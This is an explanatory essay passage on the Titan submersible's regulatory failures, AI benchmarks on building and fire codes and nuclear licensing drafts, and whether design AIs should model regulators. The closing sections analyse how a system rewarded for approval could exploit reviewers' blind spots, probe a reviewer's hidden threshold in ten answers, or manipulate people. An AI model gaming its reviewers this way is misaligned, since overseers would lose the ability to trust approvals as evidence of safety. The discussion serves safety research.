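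Separation makes a wall easier to bend because resistance to bending rises with the cube of thickness. Five bonded layers of equal thickness have a stiffness proportional to 5³, or 125. If the wall splits after the first and third layers, and the pieces can slide freely, the total falls to 1³ + 2³ + 2³, or 17, about 14 percent of the original. Titan would have lost less stiffness wherever the glue still held or pressure squeezed the layers together, and it reached the wreck twice more after the bang. But a separated layer can buckle inward by itself and peel away from its neighbors.

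The NTSB believes this kind of buckling destroyed the hull, after further damage from a cause it couldn't identify. OceanGate had left Titan outdoors in Newfoundland over the winter, when trapped water might have frozen and expanded, then towed it about 2,900 miles through open ocean in 2023. Titan's last dive was its first deep one in almost 11 months. The Canadian board emphasizes damage that built up with each dive.

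The U.S. Coast Guard announced its findings in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (August 2025). According to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, the board found that the primary contributing factors included OceanGate's inadequate process for design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and Neubauer called the deaths preventable.

### Avoiding the regulator

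A former Coast Guard captain recalled that OceanGate had discussed certifying an earlier submersible, the Antipodes, with the Coast Guard but found the conditions unworkable. Coast Guard guidance limited dives to depths where rescue was possible, which meant 45 meters if the rescuers were ordinary divers. It also required credentialed pilots and routes designated in advance. With Titan, OceanGate relied on a set of labels instead.

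| Label | How OceanGate used it | Legal position, as the NTSB describes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Experimental" | For Titan | Neither the Coast Guard nor the classification societies had such a category for vessels carrying passengers |
| "Mission specialist" | For paying clients, who could help with small tasks | The law's exception for crew covers people paid for their work aboard who have not paid for the trip |
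| Oceanographic research vessel | For its two earlier submersibles, which also carried paying clients | A real category, for vessels employed only in research, with a Coast Guard letter in place of a passenger certificate |
| No registration | Titan had no flag in any country | A US-owned vessel with no foreign flag still counts as a vessel of the United States |

The Coast Guard concluded that Titan had been subject to inspection all along. Under a law passed in December 1993, one paying passenger was enough to require inspection, but the Coast Guard's guidance still gave the earlier threshold of more than six. The NTSB does not rule on whether companies break the law, but it noted OceanGate's "intent to avoid safety oversight" by giving tasks to paying clients.

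An OceanGate technician who had served in the Coast Guard testified that he told Rush a paying client was still a paying client under a new title. The technician, who resigned afterward, said Rush replied that he would "buy himself a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

The labels therefore didn't put Titan beyond the Coast Guard's legal authority, but nobody inspected it. Canada's transport department knew that Titan was working out of St. John's but not that it was unregistered. OceanGate's former director of marine operations complained to the US federal workplace safety agency in 2018, but neither that agency's investigator nor the responsible Coast Guard officer could later recall any contact with the other about the case.

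OceanGate wasn't the only company looking for exceptions. A Marine Technology Society representative testified that, after the 1993 law, makers of small submersibles all defined their products as something other than tourist craft. Knowing which words trigger an inspection, and which agencies don't communicate with each other, would help an honest applicant choose the right office to approach, but OceanGate used similar knowledge to avoid all of them.

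### What the designers lacked

Understanding regulators better would not have made Titan safer. The hazard was water pressure, which every builder of a deep submersible knows about. An engineer who had never heard of a classification society could have listed what a review needed to establish: how strong the hull was as built, how many dives it could survive, how it would fail, and what would give warning.

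OceanGate's own staff had raised these concerns. In January 2018, the director of marine operations reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in the ends of the first cylinder, and the company fired him within days. In 2019, after the first hull cracked, the director of engineering refused to approve that summer's expedition and lost his job soon afterward. According to Dockwalk, the Coast Guard found that Boeing and a University of Washington laboratory had stopped working with OceanGate when it didn't follow their testing and safety recommendations.

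None of these people could permanently stop Titan from diving. The closest anyone came was the cancellation of the 2019 expedition. A classification society could at least have withheld its certificate, but OceanGate was free to abandon the classification process, and did. An outside review might also have missed something, as the FAA's did when it overlooked Boeing's assumption about the 787's battery. But with Titan, a reviewer would only have had to ask for a successful test of a model made the same way as the hull.

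### Changes since the accident

The Coast Guard and the workplace safety agency have set up joint training and procedures for complaints like the one in 2018. In October 2025, the NTSB issued nonbinding recommendations that the Coast Guard convene experts to study crewed submersibles, write regulations based on the experts' findings, and correct the 1993 guidance.

Canada's transport department issued a bulletin in April 2026 on passenger submersibles in Canadian waters. It relies on standards that already existed when Titan was diving and adds a duty to report dive operations. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada called it a step in the right direction but noted that bulletins aren't enforceable. The board wants Canada to require compliance with a 2001 circular from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. Under the circular, passenger submersibles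 should meet the requirements of a recognized organization, usually a classification society, or standards that the country of registration accepts.

The Canadian proposal would cover any crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, dives in Canada's waters or exclusive economic zone, or has a Canadian support ship. The Titanic lies outside that zone, and Titan was not registered anywhere, so only the last condition would have applied to the 2023 dive. An operator could avoid that condition by hiring a ship from another country. Both boards have therefore also asked for the circular to become binding internationally, which would require action by the IMO's member states.

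## What AI systems have done with codes and licensing documents

In all six cases, people read the older rules, worked out what they were for and argued with officials. Researchers have begun to test large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, on parts of that work. Most of the measured results concern applying existing rules. There is much less evidence about reasoning from a rule's purpose, and the evidence about drafting comes mainly from organizations that want faster licensing.

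### Applying written rules

*DesignQA* (2024), one of the earlier tests, contained 1,451 questions based on the 140-page rulebook for Formula SAE, a competition in which students design, build and race a car. Scores run from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the whole rulebook with each question, performed best at first. In *MCERF* (2026), Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues ran the benchmark with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Their system finds the relevant pages and gives them to the model as images, which preserves tables and diagrams.

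| Task | GPT-4o with the whole rulebook | Best version of MCERF |
|---|---|---|
| Quote a numbered rule | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| List every rule about a part | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Name a highlighted component | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Decide whether a component appears in an image | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Decide whether a drawing meets a rule on dimensions | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Decide whether performance data meet a rule | 0.94 | 0.94 |

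The right-hand column shows the best of several versions for each task. Its average is 0.793, the figure Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report. Their main version alone averages about 0.75, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o with the whole rulebook. Much of the benefit is lower cost, because sending the whole rulebook every time can cost up to 25 times as much as sending extracts.

The weakest result, on listing rules, matters most for a novel design, because an applicant has to find every rule the design might break before arguing about any of them. The score combines the share of relevant rules that the system found with the share of its listed rules that were relevant. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.56 would mean the system missed 44 percent of the relevant rules. The useful rule may also be in an unexpected place. For example, the designers of the garage beside the railway used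 a rule about streets to win their argument about a wall.

Construction documents are harder because the information is spread over many drawings. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 196 tasks based on documents from public projects, many with errors that experts had planted. With extra document tools, two of the models found the right drawing every time. The models caught every error that was detectable from the text alone, but they averaged 5 out of 100 when they had to follow a line across a drawing to see what a label pointed at.

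The models did almost as badly at reviewing submittals, the documents in which a contractor shows what it plans to install. The best score was only 23.1 out of 100, mostly because the models reported problems that weren't there. This is the task closest to an official's review. Mankodiya and colleagues acknowledge that it involves professional judgment, so part of the low score may reflect disagreement with the grader. Each model had one attempt per task. Three of the four authors work for Nomic, the company whose tools the study tested.

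The most recent results on building codes come from Hong Kong. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on the city's fire safety code. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer checked them. On 400 multiple-choice questions, most of the commercial models scored between 80 and 90 percent. Grok-4 scored highest, at 90 percent, possibly because it could search the web. Its score fell to about 84 percent when the prompt didn't mention Hong Kong.

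The models did less well on open questions. Architects and engineers rated answers from five models on a scale that gave 60 to an answer that left out critical information, 30 to one with invented content, and 0 only to one that fundamentally misunderstood the rule. The models' average accuracy scores fell between about 57 and 65. That range includes a small model with about 7 billion parameters, so the larger models' advantage on multiple-choice questions nearly disappeared when they had to explain a rule.

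The researchers also dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed widely about the answers. Some of that disagreement may have been about how to apply the rating scheme, but the questions came from a published code and the experts were all professionals registered in Hong Kong. If these professionals can't agree on an answer, a designer may need to know how the local authority reads the rule.

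### When experts supply the interpretation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, avoids that problem by having people interpret the rules first. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Experts rewrite each rule as an unambiguous sequence of checks, then label the doors, stairs and other elements of a digital building as passing, failing or needing attention. Language models write a program to apply the rule, run it on the building, compare its results with the experts' labels and revise it, for up to 30 rounds. The program is then tested on a different building.

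Anand and colleagues tried this on ten requirements. Of the elements labeled by either the program or the experts, their score is the share on which the two agreed. The average across four models was 0.47 when a single model worked from the written rule alone and 0.85 with the full system. GPT-5.5 scored about 0.98 and cost $4.59 per requirement, excluding the experts' time. The scores are for the best program from each run, so a user who couldn't tell which was best might get somewhat worse results.

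These are the strongest results in any of the tests, and they came after people had decided what the rules meant. The experts' instructions alone weren't enough, since the models did much better when they could test their programs on a building. The system sends cases that geometry can't settle, such as a staircase with an ambiguous shape, to a person for a manual check. A novel design might produce many such cases.

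### Ordinary meaning and purpose

Researchers studying language models now use Hart's rule against vehicles in a park, which he and Fuller debated in 1958, as an example. Some American judges consult these models about the meaning of words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In an animal-cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day.

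Supporters argue that a language model reflects how most people use a word, whereas a judge can choose whichever dictionary supports the desired result. They also expect models to be cheaper and more consistent, but the consistency is doubtful. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which models' legal interpretations were not robust and their answers correlated at best moderately with people's answers to similar questions. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a question is framed, but still sometimes give an implausible answer when they must choose yes or no.

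These experiments concern ordinary meaning, so they are only indirect evidence about the reasoning a novel design requires. In the cases of Fuller's memorial truck and NuScale's exemption from Criterion 17, the words were clear and the argument was about purpose. A model could match ordinary speakers perfectly on the meaning of "vehicle" or "electric power system" and still be no help in either case.

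*LegalBench* (2023), an older collection of legal tasks, comes slightly closer because some of its questions are about methods of interpretation. To answer them, a model has to decide whether a passage from a judge's opinion relies on the plain meaning of a statute. But recognizing someone else's method is much easier than reasoning from a purpose to a new result.

A more direct experiment would keep a rule's wording the same and change its stated purpose. For example, if a park bans vehicles, a heavy but silent electric cart does little harm when the ban is meant to keep the park quiet, but is as bad as a truck when the ban is meant to protect a fragile lawn. Researchers could check whether a model's answer changes with the purpose and stays the same when they reword the question. They could then give the same cases to building officials, whose answers would matter more to an applicant than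 ordinary speakers' answers.

### Drafting reactor documents

Automated drafting attracts interest because design applications can take a great deal of money and labor. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NuScale's first design application required more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labor.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed trial, in which Idaho National Laboratory used a Microsoft tool to draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The reactor would operate in a test facility under Department of Energy authority, so the document was not an NRC application. The tool splits engineering documents into short passages, retrieves those that seem relevant to each section,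 and gives them to a language model, which writes the section. Government security rules limited the laboratory to GPT-4o, which was almost two years old.

Nuclear safety analysts found that the draft included emergency core cooling and control with boric acid, features that other reactors use but this one did not rely on. It also listed the reactor's heat output as 600 megawatts, although the facility can host at most 20. Such mistakes are especially worrying for novel designs because a language model is trained on far more text about conventional reactors than about any new one, and may fill gaps in the new design's documents with conventional features. When the researchers let the tool retrieve less relevant passages, the draft included more material that was plausible for a nuclear plant but had no clear basis in this reactor's documents.

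The analysts also complained that the draft did not clearly show how the plant's equipment was classified for safety. Oklo's application to the NRC failed partly because it lacked information on the same subject.

Sinha Roy and colleagues compared models on only one section, a description of the plant's main structures. Newer models scored higher, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Quality | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
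|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |

For example, the design documents allowed the containment to leak up to 5,500 cubic centimeters per second in a test. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave this figure correctly, while the Microsoft tool gave 10,500. A better model would therefore probably fix some of the problems in the full chapter. But the section mainly required a model to collect and arrange facts from documents. The model did not have to persuade a regulator that an unusual feature was safe.

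The analysts estimated that the flawed draft would still save about half the time needed to write the document. The laboratory's report later calls this a "demonstrated" saving, but the figure is the reviewers' judgment, not a comparison of hours worked.

The Department of Energy made a larger claim, that a tool from the company Everstar took about a day to produce a 208-page chapter of an NRC license application, which would normally take a team four to six weeks (Nuclear News, *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026). The chapter was a proof of concept, and the article doesn't give an error rate or the time experts would need to correct the draft. One expert described the chapter as consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version.

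Everstar's tool had trouble distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its operating ranges. An operating range is where a value such as temperature should normally stay, and a safety limit is the point beyond which the plant may no longer be safe. The numbers may appear side by side in a design document, and a draft that confuses them could misstate the safety margin. To tell them apart, a reader has to know what each number is for.

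People supplied much of the regulatory knowledge in this trial too. Experts wrote instructions for the tool that specified what each section should contain and how the material corresponded to the regulations. The result is therefore evidence that a language model can follow an expert's account of what the NRC wants, but not that it could have worked this out itself.

AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that it is unsafe to speed up nuclear licensing with documents written by language models. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* cites research on how often models state falsehoods. The errors in Idaho support this concern, since a reviewer could easily miss a single wrong leak rate in a long document. But a complete ban would also rule out less risky uses, such as searching human-written documents for contradictions. The Department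 of Energy says Everstar's tool can do this, but it has not published a measured success rate.

Sam Rieck and N. Prasad Kadambi see AI as a way to make better use of Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rules. In a September 2026 report, excerpted in the investor Nucleation Capital's article *Nuclear AI, Key to Implementing Part 53’s Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Licensing* (2026), they argue that Part 53 lets companies justify a design through structured decisions, but that companies misread it as one more set of procedures. They think AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps) can now do the extensive work this justification requires.

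Rieck and Kadambi call their report a policy argument, and part of it weakens their conclusion. They list earlier NRC reforms that also offered flexibility and say these were adopted slowly for reasons that were "not technical". If the obstacle was habit among applicants and regulators, cheaper analysis may not remove it.

### A simulated review

Dave and colleagues at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories simulated both sides of a review. One group of AI agents played the NRC and another played an applicant seeking approval for software that detects faults in a sodium system. Each side had its own documents, and a shared record kept every message.

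In the first exchange, the NRC agent asked for the software's false-alarm rate and how quickly it would detect a fault. The applicant's agent answered, and the exchange ended. In the second, the NRC agent asked for proof that the software had been properly tested. Two rounds revealed that the test reports were incomplete and that nobody independent had reviewed them. The NRC agent drafted a formal request for information, which a human reviewer would have to approve before it was sent.

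The example shows how routine questions might avoid a formal process that typically takes 60 to 90 days per round. Because the researchers built both sides, it doesn't show that the real NRC would have asked the same questions or accepted the same answers. They project that such a system would cut a review from 42 months to 15 and its cost by 50 to 77 percent.

They base their optimism partly on 1,236 documents from NRC reviews of advanced reactors. A language model classified 95 percent of these as having no "blocking issue", such as waiting for guidance from the NRC or data from a supplier. But many of the documents were answers that required new analysis or a revised section. An engineer might need months to produce such an answer, even without waiting for anyone else, so the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the work an AI agent could do.

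The same documents also record what reviewers asked and how applicants replied, so a system trained on them might learn the agency's practice and predict the questions a new design would face. Its predictions would be less reliable for a design that raised a new issue. For example, an archive from before 2016 would have contained little to suggest that NuScale and the NRC would spend years arguing over Criterion 27.

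### AI on the regulator's side

Regulators have started using AI as well. Dave and colleagues describe a pilot program that the US Patent and Trademark Office launched in October 2025, in which an AI tool finds up to ten relevant earlier documents before an examiner sees an application. The NRC's plan for AI runs through fiscal year 2027 and includes support for regulatory decisions. The Idaho laboratory hopes to let Energy Department reviewers query a reactor's design records through an AI system.

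People remain responsible for the decisions. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to provide human oversight, assess impacts, and keep monitoring wherever an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant legal or safety effects.

These tools would change what modeling a regulator involves. An agency's practice has so far been what its staff do, but if the staff use a program to search for precedents or draft questions, practice also includes how the program behaves. An applicant could study that behavior without knowing an official's beliefs or fears, particularly if the applicant could run the same program. Expectations that were once hard to discover might become ordinary requirements, as the NRC staff's reading of Criterion 27 did.

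The same access would make evasion easier, because an applicant could keep rewording a document until the program produced no more questions, without changing the design. If the applicant and the regulator used the same language model, both copies might also miss the same unstated assumption, as Boeing and the FAA did with the 787's battery.

Understanding people would still have some value, because a reviewer may trust the program's output completely or ignore it, and an applicant would want to know which.

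### Designs with no applicable code

All of these tests began with a rulebook, a fire code, an expert's version of a rule or a safety document template that people had already written. None required a system to propose requirements for a product that no code covered, as the FAA had to do for Joby's air taxi. The tests also involved buildings, reactors and a student racing car, so they are weak evidence about aircraft or medicines.

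Past cases could test that ability. Researchers might give a system the battery rules that existed in 2004 and a description of the 787's lithium-ion cells, then ask what requirements the battery should have to meet. The graders would need to consider what later went wrong, because the FAA's 2007 conditions left out containment, and a system graded only against them could get full marks while leaving it out too. But a current language model was probably trained on accounts of the 787's battery fires, so it might reproduce the answer instead of working it out. An invented product, or one approved after the model's training, would be a fairer test.

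The existing results also can't show how well a domain-restricted AI would do, because every system tested used a general language model trained on text about people and institutions. Researchers could give a model only the facts about a hazard, then add the recorded purposes of the old rules, then an agency's past correspondence, to see how much each addition improved its proposals. This would measure the value of the extra documents, but the model would still have whatever it had learned about regulators in training. A proper test of the restriction would need a system trained without that knowledge.

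## Whether a design system needs to model regulators

The case for keeping knowledge of people out of a design system rests mostly on argument, because the relevant experiments have removed other kinds of knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant made the argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), when Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. They were mainly concerned about models of how people evaluate things, such as a program that accurately predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. A program that predicts whether a building official will approve a timber tower is a specialized model of this kind.

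### The reasons for leaving people out

Suppose engineers ask a very capable system to design a transit network for a new city. They first try it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking networks with measurements and arguments to support them. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, those results are good evidence, because it had no way to aim for what would look sensible. If it can also predict what the engineers will approve of, the networks may look sensible partly because of that ability. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams. The student's marks go up, but they become a worse measure of what the student knows.

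Leaving people out of a design system's model doesn't remove the problem entirely, because engineers who reject poor designs and then adjust the system will, over many rounds, favor versions whose faults they can't see. But this selection is slow, whereas a system that models its reviewers can use that model at every step of its search.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main reason was the risk of manipulation. A good psychological model of people makes it much easier to find loopholes, hide activities or persuade people, so a small error could turn a system that understands people into one that exploits them. They also worried that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might act as an agent with its own aims. Neither seems likely with a rough model of how an agency interprets its rules.

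They admitted that such a system would be hard to use. Somebody has to turn a vague wish into a precise task, and explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. They wanted this done without human models inside the machine but had no method to offer. The task itself would also reveal some information about people, since a transit network, for example, is for passengers. Systems with human models might also perform better, which would pressure everyone else to use them.

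The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar plan in 2020 under the name "STEM AI". Developers would train a system only on mathematics, science and engineering, then inspect its internal workings to check that it modeled nothing else. Hubinger warned that such a system might still create another system without the same limits. He also thought it couldn't help with research on making AI safe for people, so it might speed up technology without speeding up work on controlling it.

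Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thinks developers would do better to improve human oversight. He and Garrabrant later agreed that oversight has the awkward effect of giving a system information about people. If engineers score a bridge only by whether it stands up in a simulator, the score contains very little information about the engineers. If they also correct the system's reasoning, their corrections reflect their habits and standards. Shah guessed that this might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but would hardly matter for a system that worked in sales. He said he had made up the number. A licensing review is a similar kind of oversight, because reviewers ask how an applicant knows what it claims. A system trained on their questions would learn what satisfies them.

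Garrabrant had by then come to value the restriction mainly because it might be easier to enforce. He thought inspectors might one day be able to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he doubted they could tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. If developers let a system think about regulators, even for good reasons, they lose the distinction that inspectors might be able to check.

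Shah also expected the protection to weaken as systems improved. A system somewhat better than human engineers would find it hard to deceive people it knew nothing about, but a vastly more capable one with goals of its own could quickly learn what it needed to know about them.

### What developers can actually remove

Some later proposals restrict a system's goals instead of its knowledge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", which would form causal theories from data and answer questions with probabilities. It would have no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as an architectural bet that developers can direct a system's growing ability into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended action.

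That design can include knowledge of regulators. An engineer could ask the system how likely the NRC's staff would be to accept a reactor, and get a useful answer. But if the engineer used that answer in an automated search, the search would be optimizing for approval, and the auditing problem would return even though the question-answering system had no goals of its own.

Other researchers favor many small specialist models over one general model because they think this is more practical. That wouldn't rule out modeling regulators either, since one of the specialists could be an expert on the FAA.

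The best evidence on removing knowledge comes from filtering training text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens (words or parts of words) from the training text but left biology in. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and training on unfiltered text matched its predictions of medical text with only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents worked much less well, since unfiltered training then needed about one-thirtieth of the computing power to match the result. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little ability in biology and showed no detectable loss in other sciences.

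In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text that might help someone make biological weapons out of their models' training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, but they could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Similarly, a design system trained on filtered data might know nothing about the NRC at first, but be able to use what it read in a staff letter that an engineer pasted into the prompt.

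Neither team tried to remove knowledge of people, which would be much harder because almost any text reveals something about what its writer wanted a reader to believe. Medical text is easier to identify by its vocabulary. Small traces can matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter strict enough to remove knowledge of people might leave very little prose, so developers would probably have to train the system on simulations, measurements and formal problems.

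They would also have to be careful about where those problems came from. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers told one language model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers sometimes acquired the same preference. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the effect with ordinary sentences too. Training on unrelated sentences raised a preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and training on sentences that contradicted the preference raised it by 18.1 points.

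This is weak evidence that knowledge of regulators would spread the same way. The experiments concern preferences, and the evidence for transfer comes from pairs of models built on the same base model. Results for other pairs are mixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a retraining method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Still, a developer could easily avoid the risk by generating practice problems with a physics simulator instead of a general language model.

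### Why a designer might need to know regulators

The law is a good reason for a design system to model regulators. Building officials, the FAA and the NRC must all make findings before they approve a design outside the written rules, so a system that can't represent those findings leaves out one of the conditions its design has to satisfy.

More novelty also means more findings. Boeing's battery needed one set of special conditions, while NuScale made 18 exemption requests for its second design. New features can also interact, and any pair might break an assumption that neither feature breaks alone. Three features make three pairs, and ten make 45. A system that designs beyond human ability would presumably introduce many new features at once. If people had to find out what an agency thought of every combination, they would soon be the slowest part of the process.

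A design system won't find the missing answers in physics, because officials never wrote down the reasons for some rules and settled others by judgment. Even a perfect simulation of fire would not have produced the 18-story limit for timber.

A system that doesn't know what regulators will accept could waste an entire search. Suppose it spends a month optimizing a reactor around an unusual cooling method, and NRC reviewers then refuse to accept the method. The system can't simply substitute another, because it chose the rest of the design to suit the first. If each such failure took one formal round of NRC questions, at 60 to 90 days per round, ten failures would take about 20 to 30 months. With even a crude model of the reviewers, the system might have excluded the method at the start.

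A designer can also use a model of its reviewers honestly, by pointing out what they tend to overlook. Someone at Boeing who expected the FAA to accept the 2006 nail test, and who knew how little the test proved, could have volunteered a harder one. A designer that doesn't know what its readers already understand will explain the design's hazards badly, and an official may approve a dangerous design after missing a warning on page 900.

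### Why it might not

Opponents can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the designer has to know it. People can restate the purposes of rules as hazards and performance objectives, as the committee on tall wood buildings did with its six objectives. The dispute over Criterion 27 also ended with an ordinary engineering requirement.

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) sketches a design system with this kind of separation. Users talk to an outer program that handles their language and the diagrams of their field. Behind it, another program turns the conversation into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. Separate modules generate designs, test them in simulation and store the good ones in a catalog. Another program translates the results for the users and reports any requirement that is ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to satisfy. Drexler gives hypersonic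 aircraft as one example of a suitable specialty, where structure, mechanisms, heat and airflow have to be solved together.

With a regulator involved, the outer layer would include the people who deal with the agency. For a building like Ascent, the exchange might go like this:

1. The people ask for a 25-story timber tower that survives a three-hour fire with half its timber visible.
2. The system returns a design and a list of ways it could fail, including some that no requirement mentions.
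3. The people show it to the fire department and learn that officials are worried about the sprinklers losing water.
4. They add a requirement that the sprinklers must keep working after any one water supply fails.
5. The system revises the design.

The design system gets no information about who objected or what would have persuaded them. The people who negotiate with regulators also have many published documents to read, such as the FAA's reasons for Joby's criteria. A general language model could help them search these documents, as long as its output went to them and not directly into the design system.

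The obvious weakness is that a mistake in translation becomes a mistake in the design. A system given only the emergency-landing requirement for Joby's air taxi, which concerns the occupants, might find landings that protect passengers but endanger people on a crowded street. Kumar and Garrabrant had this kind of omission in mind when they called explicit specifications fragile.

The separation can also become ineffective. If an automated negotiator with a detailed model of the NRC exchanges thousands of messages with the designer, the pair may act much like a single system that models the NRC. Drexler warned that safe components could combine into a risky system. Whether the restriction works therefore depends on what the parts send each other as well as on the information each part has.

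### Facts about people without a model of any official

Many rules exist because of how people's bodies and minds work, so a design system that knew nothing about people couldn't understand the hazards those rules address. Suppose a hall has 180 people and one door that lets out one person a second. If everyone waits two minutes after the alarm before moving, the last person leaves after five minutes, ignoring the time it takes to walk to the door. If smoke makes the hall deadly after four minutes, the design fails. A door twice as wide would cut the time to three and a half minutes. The system needs to know how fast people pass through a door, how long they hesitate and how much smoke they can survive, but not who will review the plans.

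It could receive those facts as three numbers. But the two-minute delay comes from measurements in ordinary buildings, and people in a very strange building might hesitate longer or go the wrong way. The system would then need either a model that predicts such behavior or a new number from a drill. A drill is slower, but it keeps the system's knowledge narrow and gives better evidence about the actual building.

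Other purposes need knowledge that comes closer to describing a reviewer:

| Danger | What the designer must know about people | Does it describe a reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants can't escape a fire | Walking speed, hesitation, tolerance of smoke | No |
| A pilot can't manage six tilting engines | Attention, reaction time, common mistakes | Only in a general way |
| Firefighters get trapped on an upper floor | How crews climb, search and connect hoses | Partly, because fire officials also judge the building |
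| Doctors mistake hope for a drug's benefit | How expectations distort people's reading of evidence | Yes |

A middle position is to give the system general facts about humans but no model of any regulator. This works well for the hall and the cockpit but fails for the clinical trial. To design a good trial, a system has to understand how biased observation can mislead people about whether a treatment works. The same knowledge would help it write an application that misled FDA reviewers. Developers can't withhold that knowledge from a system doing this kind of work, so they would need to restrict how the system uses it.

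Filtering experiments suggest that a restricted designer might also have trouble sorting questions about people. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognize medical text, and after training to refuse medical questions they refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model. But they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A restricted designer might similarly recognize that a question concerned people without being able to tell whether it was about escape times or an official's opinions. It would then have to pass both kinds of question to a human.

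### How much an answer gives away

Suppose a domain-restricted AI submits designs and learns only whether a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. Information theory limits how much it can learn about the reviewer this way. If the reviewer accepts a share *p* of the designs, the average information in one answer, measured in bits, is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when acceptance and rejection are equally likely. An answer that the system could have guessed carries less.

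| Share accepted | Most information per answer | Most information in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 469 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 81 bits |

These are upper limits, because some of the information is about the design rather than the reviewer. For example, when a reviewer rejects a tower that would fall down, the rejection is mostly information about the tower.

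Written reasons carry far more information than yes-or-no answers. English contains roughly one bit per character, after allowing for predictable letters, so a 170-word paragraph can hold about 1,000 bits, the most that 1,000 yes-or-no answers can convey. A 500-word rejection letter has around 3,000 characters and could therefore hold three times as much.

A low limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that chooses its questions well needs very few bits. Suppose the reviewer privately insists on a minimum fire resistance, which is a whole number of minutes from 1 to 1,024. The system submits a design that lasts 512 minutes, and the reviewer's answer eliminates half the possibilities. Each later design can halve what remains, so ten answers reveal the exact minimum, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The system could then get designs approved that last exactly that long, even where a little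 more protection would have been cheap, while knowing almost nothing else about the reviewer.

Drexler suggested starting every task from the same fixed state, so that a system can't accumulate information from earlier tasks. This would stop the designer from remembering its ten answers. But the people working with it will remember them, and will have to put what they learned into the next set of requirements if the designs are to improve. They can at least write those requirements in physical terms and leave out the reviewer's arguments. They can also keep one competent reviewer whose answers never go back to the system or to anyone who adjusts it. Approval from that reviewer would be better evidence, because the reviewer's earlier answers couldn't have shaped the designs.

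### When acceptance stops being evidence of safety

How much a reviewer's mistakes matter depends on which designs are submitted. Suppose a reviewer accepts 99 percent of safe designs and wrongly accepts 1 percent of unsafe ones. If half of the submitted designs are safe, 99 percent of the accepted ones will be safe. But if a system submits whatever its search turns up, and only one design in 1,000 is safe, only 9 percent of the designs the same reviewer accepts will be safe. The FDA reasons similarly about drug trials, where a success is more likely to be false if the treatment was unlikely to work.

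That calculation assumes the unsafe designs are not chosen for their ability to pass. A system that could predict the reviewer's mistakes, and was rewarded for acceptance, could search for the 1 percent directly. Approval would then be almost no evidence that a design is safe. This could happen without any wish to deceive, if the system's search was wide enough to include designs that exploit the reviewer's blind spots and its score didn't distinguish them from safe ones.

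Such a blind spot can be ordinary. In 2006, a system rewarded for FAA approval would have had good reason to stop testing after Boeing's nail test, but a system rewarded for limiting the damage from a burning cell would have had reason to keep testing.

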